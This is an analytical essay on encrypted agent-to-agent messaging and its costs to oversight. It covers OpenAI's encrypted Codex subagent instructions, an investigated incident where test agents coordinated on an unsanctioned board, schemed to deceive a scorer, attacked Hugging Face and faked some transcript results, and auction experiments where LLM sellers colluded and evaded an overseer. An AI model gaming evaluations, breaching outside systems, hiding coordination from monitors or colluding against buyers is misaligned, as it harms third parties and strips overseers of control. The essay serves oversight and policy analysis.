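Vaughan argues that the audit copy Remizov proposes would leave OpenAI's protection intact, because delivery and record-keeping are separate concerns. This is true if OpenAI encrypts the messages to keep out thieves or prevent tampering. But if it wants to hide the instructions from rivals who pose as customers, a readable copy in every customer's log would let those rivals read them. That would make it less surprising that OpenAI hasn't agreed to the proposal.

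### OpenAI's advice on logging

Four weeks before the change, OpenAI (2026) published *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, which describes how it supervises its own coding agents and argues that security teams need to know what agents are doing and why. Ordinary security logs show that a program started or a file changed, while Codex's logs are supposed to help explain the intention behind those events. When a security alert involves Codex, an AI agent examines the original request, the tools used, the approvals and the results, then reports to OpenAI's security team.

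Companies can export many of the same records, including users' prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked network connections. Business and education customers can also get activity logs through OpenAI's Compliance Platform.

The list doesn't mention instructions between agents, so OpenAI didn't break an explicit promise by encrypting them, but it made its own standard harder for customers to meet. For a subagent, the "original request" is the main agent's instruction, which is often the best evidence of why the subagent acted. If one of OpenAI's own subagents misbehaved, OpenAI could decrypt the instruction with its key, while a customer with the same problem would have only the ciphertext. OpenAI still lists observability, meaning the ability to see what a system is doing, among the controls it uses to run persistent agents like OpenClaw.

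### Whose ends are they?

This is end-to-end encryption only in a narrow technical sense. One model sends the message, another receives it, and the computer that relays it can't read it. But that computer is the customer's own, and both agents are working for the customer.

Knodel and Fábrega include the service provider among the parties that private messaging must keep out. OpenAI, the provider here, operates both ends and can read all the messages, but the customer, who is the only principal, can't.

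Other designs for agents' messages put the key somewhere else. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages* recommends that organisations building agents on Amazon's cloud encrypt and sign messages with separate keys for separate parts of the system. AWS also recommends that they record every delegated task, so that they can investigate later even though the messages are encrypted. A proposal submitted to the IETF would let agents that communicate over A2A set up end-to-end encrypted sessions, with credentials tied to the sending agent's identity. If each principal controls its own agent's credentials, a vendor in the middle can't read the messages.

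OpenAI's sole control of the key gives it three advantages over its customers, whatever its reason for encrypting. The most obvious is in a dispute. Suppose a company seeks compensation, claiming that OpenAI's main agent ordered a subagent to delete a database. Only OpenAI can read the order and decide whether to reveal it, and it has a financial interest in the outcome of the dispute.

The encryption also makes it harder for a company to leave OpenAI. The company can take its session logs with it, but another vendor's agent can't read the instructions in them and may have to work out from the code why the old agents did what they did. While the company stays, it can't have OpenAI's main agent pass encrypted tasks to a competitor's cheaper subagent, because only OpenAI's servers can decrypt them. The encryption therefore helps OpenAI keep its customers, though this doesn't show that OpenAI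 encrypts messages for that reason.

### What could make up for the loss

OpenAI could offer to decrypt messages on request. A company investigating an accident would send the ciphertext from its log, and OpenAI would return the plaintext. OpenAI would need to store only the keys, not the messages. It might accept this arrangement even if it encrypts messages to prevent others from copying its models. An investigator usually needs a few messages, whereas training a model takes a great many, so OpenAI could limit how many it decrypts for each customer.

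The customer would still have to trust OpenAI to return the true text. OpenAI could make later changes detectable by sending a fingerprint with each ciphertext:

$$h = H(r \,\|\, m).$$

Here $m$ is the instruction, $r$ is a long random number, and $H$ is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. In practice, nobody can find two different texts with the same fingerprint. OpenAI would put $r$ inside the ciphertext along with $m$. If OpenAI later revealed both, the customer could recalculate $h$ and compare it with the one in the log. The random number prevents the customer from testing guesses at the instruction against $h$.

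A match would prove that OpenAI hadn't changed its account since it sent the fingerprint, but not that the subagent received that text, because OpenAI operates the whole process. An independent auditor with access to OpenAI's systems could check what the subagent received, and could also decide which messages to release when OpenAI is a party to the dispute. The auditor would have to promise not to pass the instructions to OpenAI's competitors.

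Decryption on request would be too slow to stop a bad instruction before a subagent acts on it. To stop one in time, OpenAI's servers could check each instruction against rules the customer had written, such as a ban on deleting anything from a live database. The servers would report violations to the customer without revealing anything else. The customer would still miss problems that the rules didn't cover.

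Customers would be better off with an audit copy than under the current system, so the proposition that encrypted communication benefits everyone fails. They would also be better off with limited decryption by an outside auditor, which would largely meet an objection OpenAI might raise, that an audit copy isn't a fair alternative because it would expose the instructions to rivals. OpenAI would have to pay for the auditor and accept some risk of copying, but these burdens seem modest next to a customer's claim to know what instructions its own agents gave.

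A lower price could also compensate some customers. A hobbyist who uses Codex to build a game might accept unreadable instructions for a discount, since the worst outcome is a broken game. A payment company would find it much harder to decide what discount would be enough, because it may have to explain a mistake to people whose money is missing and who would receive no discount themselves.

Customers can also switch to another vendor, or stay with OpenAI and avoid the encryption. In July, Vaughan suggested using Luna for work with subagents, though this means using the smallest GPT-5.6 model. A company that builds its own application can do better by leaving OpenAI's subagent feature off and giving the main agent an ordinary tool for delegating tasks. The API sends calls to a customer's own tools in plaintext, so the company's software can log each task before passing it to another model,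 including one from another vendor. The company has to write and maintain this software, and its agents may coordinate less well than with OpenAI's system, but it can read every instruction and keep using OpenAI's best models.

This limits OpenAI's power over customers with good engineers, but less so over a small team that uses Codex as it comes and has built its work around it. OpenAI introduced the encryption in an ordinary update, and some of these customers may learn of it only when something goes wrong and they open the log. Having a choice would also protect them less if other vendors began to encrypt their agents' messages in the same way.

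## The Hugging Face attack: what investigators learned from readable agent messages

Customers of Codex can't read the instructions that pass between their agents. In July 2026, after agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI's own investigators could read the tens of thousands of plaintext messages the agents had left each other. Their findings give a good idea of what oversight would lose if agents encrypted such messages.

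### The attack and the investigation

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and each agent was supposed to work alone. On 8 July, agents began using a shared internal service as an unsanctioned message board. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, and on 13 July Hugging Face shut them out.

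METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI. They had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its reasoning trace, the text a model writes for itself as it works. OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR's.

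### What the text of the messages showed

Before these reports, Fortune (2026) had explained the attack as a search for answers to help the agents pass the test. The messages point to a less obvious motive. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

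Within four hours, the agents had a way to cheat on all their tasks, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). But they told each other that an automated scorer would also check how they had got their answers. They spent the following days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched that check on, so the agents could have submitted their first cheat and passed.

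The messages also show how the agents divided the work. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Others used words such as HOLD and VETO to keep agents from interfering with shared projects. Some agents recruited others, which had little computing budget left, for experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own tasks. When one recruit hesitated, another agent told it that it had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others, and added "please honor commit". An overseer who couldn't read the messages couldn't have distinguished this pressure from an offer of help.

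The subject of the messages changed quickly. On the first evening, agents mostly asked questions and requested help. By 10 July, most messages were about ways to deceive the scorer, and by the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of messages and files were about the attack on Hugging Face. Even then, the agents respected some limits. One asked the board for permission to email a researcher and request access to a dataset. Another vetoed the idea, and the first agent dropped it.

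### What metadata alone would have shown

Metadata would have shown that supposedly isolated agents were in contact, which was the most basic problem. Without reading any messages, an overseer could have counted more than a thousand in the first three hours, and that alone would have been a good reason to stop the test.

The times and sizes of the messages alone would not have shown what the agents were doing or pointed to Hugging Face. Traffic on the board peaked on 11 July because of the attack, but hundreds of agents helping each other with their assigned tasks could have caused the same peak.

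Encryption might also have hidden who was writing to whom. An email carries its sender and recipient outside the message body, but these agents put the names in the text itself. METR counted 24,778 messages with a named sender or recipient, and thinks its method missed many more. If the agents had encrypted the whole text, an overseer would have had to identify the senders from server logs, which might not have distinguished one agent from another.

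### What the other records added

The messages were terse and full of abbreviations, and METR found them hard to interpret without knowing what each agent was doing at the time, which the transcripts showed. METR's software traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them and identified the probable author of six more.

The reasoning traces are also the best evidence of motive. METR had an AI model label the traces of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. It identified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or earlier attempts as the main motive for about 30. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully. OpenAI's report still describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. Most agents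 apparently had both aims, so the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis.

The traces also contain reasoning that the agents did not share. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but only three to six considered alerting a human, and none did.

The messages, in turn, showed that the transcripts were incomplete. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts. Using that set, METR could match only three of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack to the agents that wrote them, though OpenAI later matched six. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the set covered about 30% of the relevant activity, and OpenAI then provided a much fuller one. Without the messages, METR might not have known how much it was missing. The messages were also a useful check because about 7% of the transcripts contained commands or results that agents had faked. The fakes METR found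 were small tests, but it couldn't rule out more convincing ones.

Investigators could not tell from the messages or their metadata why the agents had learned to behave this way. OpenAI found in the research model's training records that agents' more serious unauthorised exchanges, such as sharing data they shouldn't, had increased sharply during one training run. It also found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the role of training among the questions that METR wants outside investigators to be able to answer.

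The table summarises what investigators can establish from each kind of record. The metadata column is an inference, because the investigators always had the text as well.

| Question | Text of the messages | Metadata alone | Other records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were isolated agents in contact? | Yes | Yes | Yes, from transcripts |
| Was Hugging Face the target? | Yes | No | Yes, from transcripts and Hugging Face's own records |
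| Who assigned the work? | Yes, in most cases | Only if names stay outside the encrypted text | Yes, from transcripts |
| Why did agents join the attack? | Partly | No | Best answered by reasoning traces |
| Did training encourage the behaviour? | No | No | Yes, from training records |

### If the agents had encrypted the board

Any comparison with an encrypted board is also an inference, but the agents clearly had the skills to build one. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, agents began to sign their messages. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and the board held 429 signed messages, all in plaintext. OpenAI reports that an agent encrypted a private archive taken from Hugging Face before storing it in public. METR also counts 28 files on the board in a format produced by OpenSSL, a common encryption tool, but doesn't explain what they contained.

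Encryption would have made it harder for the agents to recruit. Agents joined because they came across messages they could read. To let newcomers in, the group would have had to leave the key where any agent could find it, and OpenAI's staff could have found it there too. A small group that already shared a key would have avoided this problem, but it would have had fewer than the 1,200 members this group had.

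If the key had stayed secret, investigators would have depended on the transcripts. These would probably still have contained much of the plaintext, because the agents wrote and read the messages themselves. METR could still have matched some ciphertexts to the actions that posted them, but it couldn't have picked out messages about Hugging Face and asked why their authors were missing. OpenAI would probably still have reconstructed most of the attack, but more slowly and with less certainty that the account was complete.

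### Readable messages that didn't prevent the attack

The messages could have helped prevent the attack only if someone had read them in time and acted on them. This is what OpenAI knew and when, according to the two reports:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training posts the first message on an earlier board |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the board |
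| 27 June | Staff responding to a security alert find that agents in an ExploitGym test are using a board, but advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI investigates an outage and replaces the affected service. The leaders responsible for handling incidents don't yet know about the board or its significance |
| 8 July | Agents start a new board, a day after the tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
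| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's systems starts the main response |
| 20 July | OpenAI copies the messages and finds the link to Hugging Face |

OpenAI staff therefore knew more than six weeks before the attack that agents were exchanging messages, although neither report says how much of the text they read. Neither describes anyone reading the board that the attackers used before 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's report as an account of several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

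Readable messages helped investigators reconstruct the attack far more than they helped anyone prevent it. All the alerts in the table came from activity on OpenAI's network and systems, not from the text of the messages. The messages didn't reveal the link to Hugging Face either. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack.

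Readable messages could also have helped prevent the data theft. On the morning of 10 July, an agent posted working Hugging Face credentials on the board, about 19 hours before agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's systems. Simple software that searched the board for credentials might have raised an alarm in time. Encryption would have ruled out such a search, though OpenAI wasn't running one. An alarm might not have been enough either, since the people who found the earlier board decided on 27 June to let the test continue.

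OpenAI has since extended its automatic monitoring of reasoning traces. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That claim needs an independent test, because OpenAI is judging its own system with hindsight. OpenAI has also told staff to pause suspicious activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false, which addresses the failure of 27 June more directly. If the monitoring works, encryption between agents would be less of a problem for OpenAI, because it could still find a plan in an agent's reasoning. This wouldn't help OpenAI's customers, who can't read the reasoning either.

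### Limits of readable text

Three people couldn't read 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. This used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided. METR found that the AI readers made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as routine diagnostics, and the AI reader didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lies by its AI readers but isn't confident that it would have caught them.

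METR identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489 of them, but ran or inspected far fewer. Readable text can also carry a meaning that only its intended recipients recognise, so banning encryption doesn't guarantee oversight.

### Keys for overseers but not for outsiders

Supporters of encryption can reply that it could shut out outsiders while overseers hold the keys. The incident partly supports this reply. Plaintext on the board also helped the attackers, because any agent that found it could copy the stolen credentials. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found secrets that earlier agents had left in readable storage and used them against OpenAI's own systems. Encrypting those secrets with a key that OpenAI held might have kept them from the later agents without hiding them from OpenAI.

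This works for channels that the overseer provides, such as the official tool through which OpenAI's models direct subagents. Agents that improvise a channel choose their own keys and don't have to share them with the overseer. OpenAI could still look for the plaintext in the transcripts, because it runs the agents and their models.

Hugging Face detected the attack and shut the agents out using its own records, but OpenAI held the evidence of why they had attacked, so outsiders would have to ask OpenAI for access. OpenAI let METR see unredacted transcripts, but it chose the period METR could study and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed thirty of those quotations into the public one. METR says the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes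 otherwise in the report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also points out that the review covered only 7 to 13 July, which left out the weeks in which agents first learned to use message boards.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong criticised these terms in response to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, required by law if companies won't grant it voluntarily.

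The messages were in plaintext, but OpenAI controlled access to them because they were on its servers. Encrypting them under OpenAI's key would therefore have changed little for Hugging Face or METR. Both would have been better off if an independent body had held an audit copy, or if several holders had each held part of the key so that OpenAI couldn't refuse access on its own.

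## Markets and negotiations: what a private channel does to those outside it

What the agents planned on OpenAI's message board harmed Hugging Face, which took no part in the conversation. In a market, a private conversation can harm outsiders without a break-in. Sellers' agents can agree on a price that buyers then have to pay, or two firms' agents can make a deal that leaves a third firm with nothing.

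A private channel lets its members coordinate and keeps others from learning what they said. Encryption provides only the secrecy, but coordination and secrecy are easy to confuse because they often occur together.

### Who can coordinate

In 1977 the economist Roger Myerson published a model of how people fare when only some of them can communicate. Suppose three firms' agents want a contract worth 1, which any two of the firms can fulfil together but none can fulfil alone. Two agents are linked if they can talk directly. Agents without a link can still coordinate through an agent linked to both.

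We can work out each agent's expected share of the prize by imagining that the agents join a group one at a time, in random order. The agent whose arrival first makes a deal possible gets credit for the whole prize. An agent's expected share is the fraction of the six possible orders in which it gets the credit. Economists call this share the Shapley value, and Myerson applied it to groups whose members can cooperate only through their links. The table shows who gets the credit in each order.

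| Order of arrival | All three linked | Only 1 and 2 linked | 1 linked to both, 2 and 3 not linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Shares of 1, 2 and 3** | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

With all the links in place, the second agent to arrive always completes a deal, so each agent gets 1/3. If only agents 1 and 2 can talk, agent 3 contributes nothing, so it gets nothing. In the last column, agent 1 is a hub. Agents 2 and 3 can't make a deal until agent 1 arrives, so agent 1 gets the credit in four of the six orders.

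A new link can hurt whoever isn't part of it. If agents 1 and 2 are linked and agent 1 then opens a channel to agent 3, agent 2's share falls from 1/2 to 1/6. If agents 2 and 3 then open a channel to each other, their shares each rise from 1/6 to 1/3, and agent 1, which had been the hub, loses half of its share. The second change may be welcome, for example if the hub is a marketplace that has been taking most of the profit from two small firms.

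People's bargaining also depends on what they know and how they can communicate. *The Effects of Communication and Information Availability in an Experimental Study* covers groups of one strong player and two weaker ones under six combinations of these conditions. The strong player's earnings depended heavily on the combination.

Two agents can profit from excluding a third even when this reduces the total for all three. Aumann and Myerson (2003), in *Endogenous Formation of Links Between Players and of Coalitions*, consider a game in which any two agents can get 60 together and all three can get 72. They note that most theories predict or assume that all three will cooperate. But Myerson's method of dividing the total gives each agent 24 when all are linked, and gives two agents 30 each when only they are linked. If agents 1 and 2 are linked, agent 1 might be tempted to add a link to agent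 3, since as a hub it would get 44 and agent 2 only 14. Agent 2 would then have a good reason to link to agent 3 too, which would leave each agent with 24. An agent that looks this far ahead will keep the exclusive link and its 30, although the three together get 12 less than they could.

This model represents who can coordinate but not who can read, so it gives a plaintext link and an encrypted one the same value. If only agents 1 and 2 can talk, agent 3 gets nothing even if it can read every message. If agents 1 and 2 encrypt their messages but accept offers from agent 3, agent 3 can still try to win one of them over by offering a better share. Encryption excludes agent 3 only where the same credentials control both reading and taking part, as on a platform that refuses messages from agents it hasn't approved. End-to-end encryption also doesn't remove a hub's power, because a marketplace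 that can't read its users' messages may still decide who gets introduced to whom.

### Who hears the message

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) is a better guide to the effects of secrecy itself. "Cheap talk" means claims that take no money or effort to make and that nobody can verify. In the paper's model, a sender knows which of two situations is true and can make claims about it to two receivers, separately or together. Each receiver then chooses between two actions and wants the one that suits the true situation.

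Let $v_1$ be how much the sender gains, in situation 1, if the first receiver acts on the truth instead of on a lie. A negative number means that the sender would prefer the lie to work. Let $v_2$ be the same for situation 2, and let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the gains from the second receiver. The sender has no reason to lie to the first receiver in private if

$$v_1 \ge 0 \quad \text{and} \quad v_2 \ge 0,$$

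and the condition for the second receiver is the same with $w_1$ and $w_2$. If both hear the same message, the sender can't lie to only one of them, so only the sums matter:

$$v_1 + w_1 \ge 0 \quad \text{and} \quad v_2 + w_2 \ge 0.$$

One of their examples is a company that deals with both a bond rater and a union. It would like the rater to think profits are high and the union to think they are low. Suppose the company's agent handles both conversations, and the gains from being believed when it tells the truth are as follows:

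| Who hears the truth | Good year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| The bond rater | +3 | −1 |
| The union | −1 | +3 |
| Both together | +2 | +2 |

A good rating is worth most in a good year, when the company has profitable projects to fund, and modest wage demands are worth most in a bad one. In private, the agent would always tell the rater that the year was good and the union that it was bad. Neither could learn anything from this, so both would ignore it. In a shared conversation, the agent does best by telling the truth, so both can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. Encrypting the two conversations separately would remove it, and the rater and the union would both lose useful information. The company might lose as well, because it could no longer convince either of them.

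Making messages public can also keep agents from being honest. Suppose a retailer's agent tells a supplier how much demand it expects. The retailer wants neither empty shelves nor unsold stock, so it benefits from telling the supplier the truth. But if the message is public, a rival that learns demand is high would open a shop nearby, which gives the retailer a reason to understate demand.

| Who hears the truth | High demand | Low demand |
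|---|---|---|
| The supplier | +1 | +1 |
| The rival | −3 | +1 |
| Both together | −2 | +2 |

If the rival can read the messages, the retailer will claim low demand even when demand is high, and the supplier will have to guess. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, and suggest that it also explains why letters of recommendation are private and why public treaty talks can turn into posturing. Encryption makes an honest forecast possible here. The rival is no worse informed than before, because it could not have relied on the plaintext messages. The well-stocked retailer may still take some of the rival's customers, but the rival has no claim to be protected from ordinary competition.

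In this model, a sender who would be honest with each receiver in private would also be honest with both in public, so secrecy can help communication only if the sender has a reason to mislead at least one of them. Privacy can help more in richer models. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008) considers three possible situations instead of two and finds cases in which the sender can convey information in private but cannot say anything credible in public.

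The sender may also prefer a private channel because nobody learns anything from it. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion and wants both to stay. A buyer's agent could do the same to two suppliers competing for a contract. If each thinks it has an even chance, both may keep factory space free, which gives the buyer a reserve at the loser's expense. If both suppliers could read the agent's announcement, the loser would know to use the space for other work. In separate encrypted conversations, the agent can encourage both without telling either anything credible.

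Signatures could restore some pressure to be consistent without making the conversations public. If the company's agent signs its private messages, the rater can show the union what the agent wrote, so the agent risks being caught if it tells them different stories. This works only if the rater and the union are in contact and free to share the messages they received. A channel designed for deniability would make it harder to show what the agent wrote.

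### How people behave with one listener or two

*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2010) tested the theory with 48 Princeton students. A computer chose heads or tails, and the sender saw the result and sent the message "heads" or "tails". Each receiver then picked an action, and everyone earned points. The students played 18 rounds in pairs, then 20 in groups of three, in which both receivers saw the same message. Messages that carry no information should match the truth half the time.

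| Game | Who received the message | Sender told the truth | Receivers acted on the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual discipline | First receiver alone | 43% | 81% |
| | Second receiver alone | 63% | 85% |
| | Both | 94% | 95% and 92% |
| Subversion | First receiver alone | 97% | 97% |
| | Second receiver alone | 72% | 56% |
| | Both | 80% | 22% and 69% |

Adding a second listener changed the senders' behaviour in the direction the theory predicts. In the mutual discipline game, senders were far more truthful in public than in private. In the subversion game, the first receiver trusted the sender far less when a second receiver was also listening. This drop in trust was larger than the theory predicts, although senders still told the truth fairly often.

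In the mutual discipline game, private messages did more harm than the theory predicts. Rational receivers should ignore them, but the students acted on more than 80% of them, including those from senders who told the truth less than half the time. A person who trusts an agent's private assurances could therefore lose more from secrecy than the theory predicts.

The students also missed some of the benefit of public messages. In a third game, a good relationship with one receiver gave the sender a reason to be honest with both. Senders told the truth 92% of the time, but the other receiver believed them only 17% of the time. Receivers apparently considered their own conflict with the sender but overlooked the other listener. Such mistakes became rarer as the students gained experience. Language-model agents may make different mistakes.

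### Sellers' agents that can message each other

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated auctions in which outsiders could lose money to agents with a private channel. Five sellers and five buyers, all language-model agents, traded a metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller \$80 and was worth \$100 to a buyer. In each round the agents named prices, and when a buyer's bid was at least as high as a seller's asking price, they traded at the average of the two prices.

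In one condition, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers, and the buyers couldn't read these messages. The instructions told the sellers to make as much profit as possible and didn't mention collusion. In another condition, the sellers had no channel. The researchers ran ten sessions of each condition using GPT-4.1, and then added an overseer, pressure from a chief executive, or both.

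| Condition | Average price (95% interval) | Sellers' total profit (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | \$87.71 (86.18–89.69) | \$613 (385–919) |
| Messages between sellers | \$90.52 (88.06–92.87) | \$451 (381–521) |
| Messages and an overseer | \$86.24 (85.15–87.30) | \$365 (258–481) |
| Messages and pressure for profit | \$96.26 (95.84–96.60) | \$378 (200–593) |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | \$96.16 (95.65–96.55) | \$450 (326–579) |

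Sellers tried to coordinate much more when they could send messages. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored their private reasoning for signs of coordination and gave significantly higher scores to sellers with a channel. Those sellers' asking prices also stayed high on average and became more alike over the session.

The evidence that this hurt buyers is weaker. The average price rose by \$2.81, but the intervals overlap. Agrawal and colleagues treat \$90, the midpoint between cost and value, as the competitive price. But with equal numbers of identical buyers and sellers, any price from \$80 to \$100 could balance supply and demand, so the difference between the conditions is more informative than whether one average is slightly above \$90.

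The sellers charged more per lot when they could talk, but their average profits were lower, which suggests they made fewer trades. Dividing the average profit by the average margin gives very roughly 43 trades per session with messages and 79 without. If that is right, the buyers lost more from trades that never happened than from higher prices. The sellers lost too, so a failed cartel can leave everyone worse off. But profits varied widely between sessions, and ten sessions aren't enough to be confident about this.

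The overseer was another AI agent that read the sellers' messages and scored them for collusion. The researchers warned the sellers about it and threatened to revoke their trading licences. If the overseer gave the highest score, all sellers could use at most five characters per message for the rest of the session. The average price fell by \$4.28, to slightly below the price without any messages. Some sellers kept signalling with single characters, such as "~" for keeping prices the same and "↓" for lowering them, and others used emojis. One planned a message that would seem open to sharing information "without signaling collusion or price fixing".

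This result supports oversight in general, but doesn't show how much of the effect came from the overseer's ability to read the sellers' messages. The sellers also faced a threat and, once caught, a limit on what they could write. Encryption would have stopped the overseer from judging the messages, but a regulator could still threaten sellers or shut down their channel.

Oversight also failed when a message from the chief executive told each seller that it would be "decommissioned" if it didn't keep healthy profit margins. Prices rose to about \$96, and the overseer made almost no difference. It's unclear how much of this was collusion, because each seller may have independently refused to go lower. Agrawal and colleagues didn't test this pressure without a channel, which would have helped to settle the question.

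### Bargaining between unequal agents

The choice of model can move prices as much as a private channel does. When Agrawal and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for all the sellers, the average price was \$88.63, against \$91.44 when all were GPT-4.1. This \$2.81 gap is the same as the gap between sellers with and without messages, and again the intervals overlap. Someone who looked only at prices might therefore mistake the effect of a tougher negotiator for that of a secret agreement.

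Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, measured such differences in one-to-one bargaining. Nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family each played buyer and seller in every pairing. They negotiated the prices of 50 real products (electronics, vehicles and homes). Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew an estimate of the wholesale cost. The buyer's agent had one of five budgets, from below that estimate to 20% above the retail price.

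To estimate what a weaker agent costs its user, the researchers used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared deals on the same products. Weaker buyers paid about 1% to 2% more than a strong buyer facing the same strong seller. Weaker sellers took in 7% to 14% less than a strong seller facing the same strong buyer. These figures compare prices, so the weaker sellers' percentage loss in profit would be larger.

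These agents didn't represent real people, so the experiment can't show whether the losers would have noticed. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) can show whether people notice, because its AI agents traded on behalf of the company's employees. The trading lasted a week in December 2025, and 69 employees took part with \$100 each. An AI first interviewed them about which belongings they wanted to sell and what they wanted to buy. Their agents then posted offers and haggled in channels on Slack, the company's messaging platform, without asking the employees to approve anything.

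Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus runs was real, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over \$4,000.

People with the stronger agent did better. For the same item, an Opus seller got \$2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid \$2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial in a market where the median price was \$12. The same broken bicycle, with the same owner and buyer, went for \$65 when Opus sold it and \$38 when Haiku did. Opus users also completed about two more deals each.

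The people with weaker agents mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time.

Hidden messages don't explain why employees didn't notice the disadvantage. One of the two mixed runs was visible on Slack, so they could read how their agents had bargained. The survey also showed them their results from all four runs. But Anthropic hadn't told them which model represented them, and an owner reading a polite exchange about a bicycle has little reason to suspect that another agent would have got \$27 more. Anthropic could see the difference because it compared the same items across several runs, which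 an ordinary customer can't do.

The experiment's participants were volunteers trading with colleagues for small sums, so people might watch more closely when selling a house. They might also find it harder to judge a price if every deal took place in an encrypted channel. In an open market, people can see what their neighbours paid for similar goods. If those prices are hidden, a customer with a weaker agent loses one of the few signs of a bad deal. Publishing final prices, but not the negotiations behind them, would preserve much of that protection.

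### Separating secrecy from talk and skill

None of these experiments with language models varied encryption alone. The table shows which comparisons would isolate each effect and how much of each comparison the experiments cover.

| Comparison | What it isolates | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No channel, or a channel that only sellers can read | Communication and secrecy together | Agrawal and colleagues: more attempts to coordinate, and prices perhaps \$2.81 higher |
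| A strong agent, or a weak one | Bargaining skill | Zhu and colleagues and Anthropic: weaker agents get worse deals |
| A sellers' channel that buyers can read, or one they can't | Secrecy from buyers | Not tested |
| A channel that an overseer can read, or one it can't, with the same threats and limits | Secrecy from the overseer | Not tested separately |

The Princeton experiment comes closest to testing secrecy, because it compared messages to one listener with messages that two listeners could hear. The effects were large, but the game was about honesty between people, which is quite different from a cartel of agents.

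Secrecy probably matters less to a cartel than the ability to communicate, since sellers can also coordinate openly. In the auction, every agent could see all the asking prices, and Agrawal and colleagues describe how a seller could use a one-cent price cut to signal that it wanted to cooperate. They also cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without exchanging messages. Reading the sellers' messages wouldn't expose this kind of coordination, and banning encryption wouldn't prevent it.

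Secrecy should matter most for explicit agreements between sellers. Sellers who divide customers among themselves need to agree on who gets whom, which is hard to do through prices alone. If buyers could read that agreement, they could complain to a regulator or look for another supplier. Encryption would hide this evidence from buyers, who have a good claim to competition among sellers. Encryption used this way does not benefit everyone, even if it also protects the sellers' messages from thieves.

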